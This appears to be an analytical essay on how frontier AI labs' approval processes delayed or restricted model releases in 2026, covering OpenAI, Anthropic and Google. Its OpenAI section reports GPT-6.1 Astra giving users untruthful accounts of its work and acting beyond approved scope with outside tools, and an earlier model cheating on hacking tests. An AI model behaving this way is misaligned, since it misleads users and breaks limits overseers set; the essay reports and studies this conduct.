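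OpenAI started strengthening Astra's safeguards at least 25 days before it confirmed that the model was Critical. This probably saved time, because much of the same work would otherwise have started in September.

The training pauses are harder to date. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It described this pause in the past tense, so the pause had probably begun by 4 August, before the announcement about Astra. Security incidents involving OpenAI's agents preceded the pauses in both August and September.

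During the pause, engineers isolated the computers used for training and extended the systems that monitor models for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. After the two weeks ended, a "significant number" of Astra training and testing jobs still had to wait until engineers could move them to more secure machines.

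OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. The run was for future versions of Astra, so the hold probably didn't delay GPT-6 Astra, but it could have delayed GPT-6.1 or a later model.

By 1 September OpenAI had much more evidence about Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very difficult hacking tasks and a chance to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards applied to ordinary users' requests, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

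OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient and released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Selected organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. This let it release the rest of the model sooner than if every customer had needed full access.

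### What the tests found in GPT-6.1

About three weeks after that launch, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models again. Training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The statement gave no date, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so OpenAI had either done most of its training before the pause or ended the pause within weeks.

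The company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the following week. It had planned to launch the model in October, Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. GPT-6.1 was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways.

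One was honesty. GPT-6.1 did not always give users a truthful account of what it had and hadn't done. The other was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", which means staying within the task the user has approved. GPT-6.1 would go ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that OpenAI wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it to users" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

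Jain also said that GPT-6.1 had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle is more useful for long tasks, but sometimes the obstacle is a limit that the user set on purpose. Training the model to stop more often could make it safer but less useful, which helps explain why a quick fix may not have been available.

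The comparison with GPT-6 Astra set a demanding standard, because OpenAI had called that model its most aligned to date, meaning the one that best kept to what people wanted from it. GPT-6.1 could have been less aligned than GPT-6 Astra and still more aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had been willing to release. If so, the company cancelled a model it might have accepted a few months earlier.

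"Cancelled" may not be the right word. Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while Beaumont called it a delay. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, noted that the company could still launch the model later. According to Davis (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, a short second-hand summary of the Journal's report, OpenAI planned to keep using the same base model for research. If GPT-6.2 came from that base model, OpenAI in effect delayed GPT-6.1, fixed it and gave it a new number, but that is a guess.

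### Who decided

In its accounts of 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI uses "we" throughout. It doesn't name anyone who ordered a hold or mention the Safety Advisory Group, the safety committee or the full board. Under the company's rules, executives make the decision, but a committee can halt a release. Safety staff most likely reported their findings and executives then decided, but this is an inference from the rules.

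The GPT-6.1 case is a little clearer. Researchers raised the concerns and Jain explained the outcome, but neither fact shows who decided to stop the release. Jain might have had the authority to stop it, might have persuaded Sam Altman to do so, or might have been explaining a decision by the directors. The news reports attribute the decision only to "OpenAI".

The board's absence from these accounts is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that the committee did not lead these decisions. The committee's proceedings are confidential, so it could have taken part without anyone saying so. But if it had ordered a hold, OpenAI would have had a good reason to mention it. Two state attorneys general had insisted on the committee's powers less than a year earlier, and this would have been an easy way to show that those powers worked.

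Executives may also have cancelled GPT-6.1 because they expected the committee to block it, but nobody has reported this, and Jain's explanation doesn't require it.

OpenAI has been more open about who can stop work inside the company. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security limit, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. By contrast, the published rules for releases allow a model to go ahead unless the directors object.

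OpenAI also introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that Astra models must go through before employees can use them. This approval gate applies to internal use, so it can slow the company's own research as well as its products. On the day it confirmed the GPT-6.1 cancellation, OpenAI proposed going further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

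An earlier gate like this would add work during training, but it could also save time. OpenAI discovered GPT-6.1's problems, or at least acted on them, only days or weeks before the planned launch. A check halfway through training might have revealed the same problems while engineers could still change the training.

### Where the time went

| Hold | Evidence | Remediation | Decision latency |
|---|---|---|---|
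| GPT-6 Astra release | A few days before 7 August, then more tests until at least 1 September | Several weeks, at the same time as the tests | Probably short, since tests continued until at least two days before release |
| Largest training run | Smaller training runs and tests of the safeguards | New safety and security requirements, until 28 August | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of unknown length | OpenAI turned to improving future models | Unknown, but OpenAI decided before the planned launch |

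OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model, but the delay may have been shorter or longer than that. OpenAI had not announced a launch date, and the model might have needed some of those weeks anyway. The pause in reinforcement learning may also have delayed it before the warning. OpenAI said only that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release "over the past several weeks".

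Little of this looks like decision latency. On 1 September, two days before the release, OpenAI was still running a new round of attempts to break Astra's safeguards. As with GPT-4, this doesn't prove that testing determined the release date, but it makes it unlikely that the board held up a finished model for weeks.

The max(0, A − R) test can't be applied to GPT-6.1 because OpenAI never approved the model, so there is no approval date A. The company refused the release before the planned launch, so a faster decision would not have got GPT-6.1 to customers sooner. It could only have given engineers more time to work on the replacement.

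OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 because of the standard it applied, and the number of people who had to agree may not have mattered. A single executive with the same standard would also have held the model back, while a founder with a lower standard could have released it in October and accepted that it sometimes misled users. Critics of board gates can reasonably argue that independent directors make a high standard more likely. But to blame the directors for this delay, they would need evidence that the executives wanted to release GPT-6.1 and the directors didn't.

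### What the holds cost

The blogger thezvi's *AI #195* (2026) notes that OpenAI's customers had to wait until November for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 was apparently out by about 18 November, when Google released Gemini 4 Neon and the independent tester Artificial Analysis compared the two models. The wait from when OpenAI would have launched GPT-6.1 could have been as short as one day (31 October to 1 November) or as long as 48 days (1 October to 18 November), but about three to five weeks seems most likely.

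The shorter end of the range is less plausible because *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which Anthropic published on 9 November, used GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's model in its comparison table. This suggests that GPT-6.2 was either not out yet or very new.

The figure of three to five weeks also covers only the wait for a better model than GPT-6 Astra. The effect on OpenAI's later releases could be smaller if the company had always planned to release GPT-6.2 in November, because cancelling GPT-6.1 would then have removed one intermediate model and delayed nothing after it. But if the engineers had to put off other work to fix the problems, the delays could continue into 2027.

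Competitors' models outscored OpenAI's during part of the wait. On 28 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis' index of model ability, though only selected users could try it (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). In Anthropic's table from 9 November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI completes real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

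GPT-6.2 returned OpenAI to the top two about seven weeks after it cancelled a major release. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new model third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These rankings can't show what GPT-6.1 would have achieved. It might have kept OpenAI ahead in October, or Gemini 4 Carbon might have beaten it anyway. But they do suggest that any damage to OpenAI's position was temporary, at least in model ability.

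OpenAI's problems with speed began before these holds. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described the company as behind its rivals' pace of releases. The August hold may have contributed, but it can't explain a slow spring or early summer. Anthropic had insisted in August that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that the two companies might end up on different release schedules just as both were preparing to go public.

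OpenAI expects caution to keep affecting its schedule. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says that the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases. The requirements cover isolating models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them during employee use, and protecting against misuse after release. This supports the view that gathering evidence and fixing problems take up most of the time, although a company might well prefer to attribute its delays to safety work.

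On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a broader kind of restraint, in which AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise them over time (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. If rivals kept to the same limits, they couldn't get as far ahead of OpenAI while it held back a model.

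### Compute shortages and publicity

OpenAI's caution may also have a less flattering explanation. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, connected Altman's talk of a voluntary safety pause with a shortage of computing power. Customers were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that can't serve all its existing customers loses less by postponing a model that would attract more.

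The shortage doesn't explain the August hold well, since demand increased because of the launch of GPT-6 Astra. It is a more plausible explanation for GPT-6.1. But OpenAI released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week before it cancelled GPT-6.1, so the shortage did not stop every launch. OpenAI could also have released GPT-6.1 to a small group first, as it had done with GPT-6 Astra. A shortage also wouldn't explain why researchers found that GPT-6.1 was less honest than its predecessor.

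The two explanations also overlap, because a chip shortage could make safety requirements slow a release more than they otherwise would. Monitoring that adds 20% to the computing power needed to run a model is harder to provide when chips are scarce.

The timing was convenient for OpenAI's publicity. The company confirmed the cancellation the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure to show that it could control its models. The cancellation also added credibility to an earlier policy statement in which OpenAI said it would support international rules for slowing or stopping development, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities".

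But the next day was OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, where it could have announced GPT-6.1. Telling those developers that the next model had deceived its users was a damaging way to seek good publicity. The Journal published the story before OpenAI confirmed it, but Jain had given the newspaper an interview, so the company had at least some influence over how the news came out. Publicity may have affected how OpenAI presented the decision, but the failed tests are a better explanation for the decision itself.

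## Anthropic's sign-off rules and the releases it held back

Trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic elect most of its directors, which is an unusual outside check on the company. But neither the trustees nor the directors normally vote on releases. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, decides together with one designated member of staff. Anthropic has held back or restricted several models since 2022, the first before it had published any rules about releases.

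### Who has to agree

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, ties approval to Risk Reports. The company publishes these every three to six months to explain how dangerous its models are and whether the benefits justify the risks. Under the version adopted in July 2026, staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide on any plans to develop or release models. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

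| | Ordinary decision | Decision that relies heavily on comparison with rivals | Change to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide | Must approve | Propose it |
| Board | Informed afterwards | Must approve | Must approve |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Informed afterwards | Must approve | Consulted |

The policy doesn't cover disagreements between the chief executive and the officer. Both have to approve a release, so either could probably block it.

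The board and the Trust get a veto only when a decision to go ahead rests in major part on the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Both bodies must then approve the Risk Report. Anthropic would be most tempted to use this argument when careless rivals were pulling ahead, which is also when it would most want a quick answer. The policy sets no deadline for either body, so the approval requirement could cause a delay at that point.

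The August 2026 report probably didn't need their approval, at least for the section on AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic judged that risk to be low, and so did METR, an outside evaluator, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic can release a new model before the next Risk Report. If the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of its risks, which the directors and trustees don't have to approve. A board that meets once a month therefore shouldn't delay an ordinary release.

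Outside reviewers could become a bigger source of delay. Anthropic asks them to comment on a Risk Report within 30 days, and they currently review it at about the same time as the board and the Trust. The company has said it may later require the outside review to finish first, which could add about a month to any decision that needs approval from the board and the Trust.

Anthropic also has a review process for models that only its staff will use, which its *Risk Report* (2026) covers in a separate section.

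### How the rules changed

The board approved the first version of the policy in 2023. Anthropic said then that any change would need the board's approval after consultation with the Trust, and that rule is still in force.

The board lost another of its early roles in October 2024, when Anthropic stopped using tests fixed in advance. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for it to be practical for the board to approve them beforehand. This is fairly good evidence for critics of board gates, because a company that values oversight found one form of it too cumbersome. However, the board had been approving the tests, not the release of a particular model.

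Anthropic also found that its testing schedule was too tight. It had promised a full round of tests every three months, which pushed teams to test often instead of well, so it changed the interval to six months. One round under the old rule finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026).

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and dropped its pledge to stop training if safety work fell too far behind. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI, an AI governance research group, argues in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about such constraints is better than keeping promises the company wouldn't follow in practice. But GovAI worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

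Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving AI that can greatly speed up AI research. One is when it has a clear lead but can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its close competitors have strong safety measures and it hasn't matched them. In April 2026 the company clarified that it could also pause whenever it saw fit.

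Later that month Anthropic gave the Trust new powers. The trustees can request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the choice of reviewers, and receive regular briefings, but none of this lets them stop a release directly.

### What the Trust controls

The Trust's main power is over who sits on the board. In 2023, Anthropic said the Trust had five members, who would choose a growing share of the directors and eventually a majority. The board selects and oversees the chief executive. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, confirms that the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors.

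This is a slow way to stop a model. To stop next week's launch, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to overrule Amodei, or replace enough directors to do it. But the threat could affect his decisions long before anyone acted on it, especially if he expected trustees to object to a series of releases.

Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other co-founders also control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the arrangement with those of founder-run companies. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company only once enough founders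 have left.

For ordinary releases, Anthropic is closer to a founder-controlled lab than its reputation suggests. The main difference is that directors chosen by outsiders could remove Amodei.

The filing gave investors little reason to expect voluntary delays. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic presented slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do together, and warned that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. He thinks the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Five weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model.

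### The holds from 2022 to mid-2026

| Model | What Anthropic did | Who decided | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude, 2022 | Postponed release | "We", according to Amodei | At least three and a half months |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Released it with stronger safeguards | Executives, under the policy | No known delay |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Restricted access | Executives, under the policy | Depended on the customer |

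Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Amodei said on a podcast that the company held it back because it worried about starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT, so the hold lasted at least that long.

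Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" but gave no figure. ChatGPT introduced many people to AI, which makes his claim plausible, but an early Claude might not have been as popular, and a small company might not have had the chips to serve tens of millions of users. He also had an interest in describing a missed opportunity as a sacrifice.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and its detailed account of the Trust in September 2023, after this hold, so no published release rule can explain it. Amodei and his colleagues apparently chose to wait because they were worried, and a founder with sole control could have done the same.

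Claude Opus 4 barely counts as a release that Anthropic held back. The company released it in May 2025 with its ASL-3 protections, which are meant mainly to keep people from stealing the model or using it to make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 needed these protections, but it couldn't rule that out.

Turning on the stronger safeguards may have saved time. Under the rules in force that month, Anthropic could use its weaker safeguards only if it showed that a model's abilities were far enough below the danger thresholds. Showing this for Opus 4 might have taken many more tests, and with the stronger safeguards Anthropic could release the model without settling the question first.

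Anthropic had also prepared well in advance. In October 2024 it published plans for limits on who could use a model, filters that check questions and answers as they appear, slower checks for anything the filters miss, and a rapid response to new ways around them. As a result, much of the work on safeguards did not hold up the release of Opus 4 once the model was ready.

The board's clearest role in the Opus 4 release was loosening the rules. On 14 May 2025, about a week before the launch, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model. The company argued that its models weren't yet dangerous enough to justify that protection. If Anthropic followed its own procedure, the board approved the change. That approval can't have slowed the launch much and may have removed an obstacle.

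In 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected users instead of releasing it generally, because the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The policy left this decision to executives, as it had with Opus 4. The delay varied by customer, since some organisations got the model at once while others had to wait for a later model. The cost to Anthropic is also hard to estimate, because a customer who couldn't buy Mythos Preview might have gone to OpenAI or paid for another version of Claude.

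### The November 2026 decisions

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He said the company would also try a 14-day waiting period before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable.

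The six-week delay runs from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that "we" had decided to require better alignment and security before training the next generation. The quoted passage doesn't mention the board or the Trust. Amodei added that no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he may extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

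It isn't clear how much the release pause has delayed. Anthropic's *Announcements* page shows that the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, only three weeks before Amodei's announcement. If the next model wasn't ready for customers, the pause had delayed nothing by then. It will start to delay releases when a model is finished before the filters are.

The 14-day waiting period restricts research, so it doesn't have to delay a public release. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei sees it as a small first step toward a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Researchers can keep using the previous model during those two weeks, so they lose only the new model's advantage, and some of that time would probably have gone into safety tests anyway.

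The decisions went further than Amodei (2026) had promised in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In that essay, he committed Anthropic to act alone on only one measure, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies were to coordinate to limit the speed of progress, so that none had to sacrifice a commercial advantage.

Anthropic's own rules may have contributed to the change. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company told investors it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. It based this finding on what it expected from future models. Meeting the threshold could oblige Anthropic to delay if it also had a clear lead. It probably didn't, because OpenAI was so close behind or ahead. Amodei presented the delay as a choice.

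Rules that depend on thresholds can't delay anything until someone concludes that a model has crossed one. METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already passed the early warning threshold for automated research, almost four months before the company's announcement to investors.

### What six weeks cost Anthropic

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of its lead. He also put the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, so the same delay would use up a smaller but still significant share of that lead.

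The calculation assumes that every later step moves back by six weeks. Pretraining comes first, so a late start usually delays everything after it. But the delay could be shorter if Anthropic used the extra weeks to improve the training plan, or if it would have had to wait for chips anyway.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic was giving up much by pausing. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining a group of models and would now use its computing power for the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so serious that an employee would probably expose it. Anthropic has also started working with embedded evaluators, whose job includes checking that it keeps its commitments, so outsiders may eventually be able to find out whether the pause changed its plans.

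A third commenter pointed out that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. A company loses less ground by stopping for six weeks when its closest rival has also just lost several weeks.

Investors didn't seem worried by the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Shares move for many reasons, and the company had been public for less than two weeks, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that the delay had badly damaged its prospects.

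Amodei (2026) claims more broadly in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts this only in part. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

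### Has the outside check made Anthropic slow?

Anthropic had not fallen behind by November 2026, when its Claude Fable 5.2 was one of the two top-ranked models. This suggests that having trustees and extra directors does not slow a company down badly.

Its sales also grew quickly. In 2025 Fortune reported that Anthropic was on track to end the year with annualized revenue of nearly $10 billion, more than ten times its 2024 total. By August 2026 it was on course for $65 billion a year, according to Kahn (2026).

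Growth then slowed. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. Mowshowitz considered this disappointing by the company's standards and attributed it to customers disliking several Claude models, OpenAI's impressive Astra, and Fable's problems with data retention. Seasonal demand and the government order that took Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market for part of June may also have contributed. Mowshowitz does not list slow approval by the board or the Trust as a cause.

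Rank and revenue are imperfect measures of speed, though, because a company with excellent researchers could release every model a month late and still lead. Critics can therefore argue that Anthropic would have been even further ahead without its outside check, and its success can't disprove this.

The 2022 hold is more informative. It may have been the most expensive, and Anthropic chose it before publishing a release policy or explaining how the Trust would work. This suggests that the founders created the Trust because they were cautious, and that they would have held back some models even without it. Comparing Anthropic with a less cautious company would then exaggerate the Trust's effect, because the founders' caution would account for part of the difference.

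The Trust could have made Anthropic faster by helping it hire. Amodei says many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and Google's loss of senior researchers shows how much a lab can suffer when people prefer to work elsewhere. This is a chief executive's account of his own company, and he doesn't single out the Trust. Still, it is a reason to doubt that removing the outside check would only have saved time.

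Nobody has reported a case in which the directors or trustees blocked or delayed a model that Amodei wanted to release. The Trust could have influenced him privately, but in the known cases, Anthropic's executives seem to have held back models they were free to release.

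## Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, where executives or founders decide

Google promised its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June 2026 but never released it. There is no sign that an independent body had a vote on the model. That autumn, Google released four models in seven weeks under what seems to be the same approval system. That system can't easily explain both the missed release and the later run of releases, and the quality of the models explains them better.

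Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have no known independent gate either. Google's case is the most useful of the four because the company has described its approval process and many employees have talked about the delay.

### Who approves a Gemini model

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, has a Launch Review forum that approves model releases, according to the company's *Progress Report* (2026) on AI governance. Separate reviews cover the products that use those models. Google doesn't say in the report who sits on the forum or how quickly it has to decide.

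Directors come closest to the release process through the AGI Futures Council, a group of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work.) The council advises on long-term matters such as research priorities and international standards. Google doesn't describe it as having any power over individual releases.

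Outsiders test some models but don't approve them. Before Google released Gemini 3, its previous flagship generation, it gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from several independent evaluators. It then published its reasons for judging the model safe enough to release.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the company's rules for dangerous models. Before a new frontier model's first release outside the company, staff test it for abilities such as helping people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. If the model reaches one of Google's thresholds, they develop safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. For the higher thresholds, they must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough.

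Google can release such a model only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. The framework's three-sentence governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but doesn't identify that function or name a council or board. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the section as thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

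Google's gate is stricter than OpenAI's in one respect, because a Gemini model that has reached a threshold must wait until reviewers approve it, while OpenAI's 2025 framework lets a release go ahead if the directors stay silent. Google's rule could therefore cause a longer delay if the reviewers were slow or couldn't agree, even though they apparently all work for the company.

Google can also shorten reviews by skipping the full assessment for some releases. A later version of a model needs a new full assessment only if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for releasing it. A low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, can go ahead without one if the governance function agrees.

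Google's reviewers can also consider what other companies have already released. If a rival's model is just as dangerous and has weaker safeguards, releasing Google's adds less risk. Anthropic's directors and trustees must both approve a decision that relies heavily on this argument, and OpenAI must publicly announce that it is lowering its safeguards. At Google, the argument is one of several factors that reviewers may weigh.

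This argument is easiest to make for a company that has fallen behind, provided that the leading companies' safeguards are no better than its own. OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger models than Google in the summer of 2026, so safety review should have been less of an obstacle for Google then, yet its flagship model was late that summer.

### The flagship that never came out

On 19 May 2026, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, and said it looked forward to releasing 3.5 Pro the following month. Its employees were already using Pro. Pro still wasn't out in mid-July, and Bloomberg reported that it was months behind schedule.

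"Months" probably refers to an internal schedule or to hopes for a May launch, since Google's public deadline had passed only about two weeks earlier.

Bloomberg gave several reasons for the delay, according to PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* (2026). Google was trying to make Pro as good at writing code as its rivals' models. Competing groups inside the company were building their own AI coding tools. Many layers of stakeholders were also involved in preparing models for release.

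The layers of stakeholders at Google are the best evidence here for critics of approval gates. Google seems to have had these layers without giving independent directors a vote. However, it isn't clear that the stakeholders were approving anything. Some might have been fitting the model into Google Search or writing its documentation, which would take just as long if a founder made every decision alone.

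There is more evidence that Gemini 3.5 Pro wasn't good enough. *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues* (Search Engine Journal, 2026) reports that Google changed Gemini's training data in late June to improve its coding, but that one person familiar with the work told Bloomberg the results were disappointing. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google discarded several internal candidates because they didn't improve enough on Flash.

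If that is right, faster approval would have saved no time, because 3.5 Pro apparently never reached its readiness date (R in the max(0, A − R) test). The case resembles OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, except that OpenAI's model failed a safety standard and Google's seems to have failed a commercial one.

The Flash releases also suggest that the stakeholders probably didn't cause most of the delay. Google released four Flash models between 19 May and 2 September, about one every five weeks. The first became the default in the Gemini app, which had more than 900 million monthly users, and in the AI Mode of Google Search. A model used in products that large presumably has at least as many stakeholders as a flagship.

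Pro may still have needed more safety work than Flash. Google was testing 3.5 Pro with partners in July and discussing model testing with the US government. But none of the explanations reported in the press involved a failed safety test, and a Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was "shipping quickly across a wide range of models".

Some of the trouble came from earlier choices by Google's management. A DeepMind employee who worked on training told Axios that Google hadn't prioritised agentic coding, in which a model carries out long programming tasks by itself, because it was racing to defend its search business from ChatGPT. Several employees also said publicly that they had resigned over an April deal that lets the US military use Google's technology. Other employees blamed the low morale on Google being behind, so the deal may have been a minor factor. Executives who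 can decide quickly can still lose time by choosing the wrong priority or driving away staff.

Google's website still listed 3.5 Pro as "coming soon" in early September. By the end of that month, Li (2026) described it as cancelled in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. Most customers got its replacement on 13 October, 105 days after the end of June, the month Google had promised for Pro. Because Google replaced one model with another, the 105 days measure how long customers waited for a new flagship, not how late a particular model was.

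### Gemini 4 in autumn 2026

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September | Google gives Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity defenders |
| 13 October | Google opens Argon to developers, businesses and consumers |
| 28 October | Google gives Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders |
| 10 November | Google opens Carbon to paying subscribers, developers and businesses |
| 18 November | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon |

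Artificial Analysis counted Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. This was a sudden change of pace, because Argon had arrived almost a year after Gemini 3 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*).

Google first gave Argon to members of Fairwind, a controlled-access programme for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and organisations that maintain widely used software. It wanted their feedback so it could improve the model's guardrails before giving everyone else access, according to *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and a Month of AI Breakthroughs* (2026), a summary of Google's own announcements. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for examining models before release.

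Google opened Argon to the public 13 days later (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). It gave Carbon a limited release on 28 October (Park, 2026, *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon Tops Benchmarks, But You Can't Use It*) and announced wider access on 10 November, also 13 days later (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

Google's explanation suggests it spent the 13 days gathering evidence and fixing problems. The identical waits suggest it may also have been following a schedule. If test results alone had set the dates, Carbon would probably have needed less time, because it was the second model of its generation and Ars Technica considered it only a slight improvement on Argon. But with only two waits to compare, the match could easily be a coincidence.

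OpenAI and Anthropic also started with limited access in 2026, for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview. The three companies differ in who approves their models, but all of them were cautious about models with strong cybersecurity skills. This suggests that the models' abilities mattered more than who had to sign off.

Carbon's wider release still left out many users. Consumers needed Google's AI Ultra plan, which starts at $100 a month in the US, to use Carbon in the Gemini app, and they had daily limits in Search (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). Google also planned to double the price for developers on 1 December. These restrictions probably have more to do with the cost of running the model than with safety, since anyone who paid could use it.

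Release intervals don't reveal the 13-day waits. Google's limited releases of Argon and Carbon were 28 days apart, and so were the wider releases.

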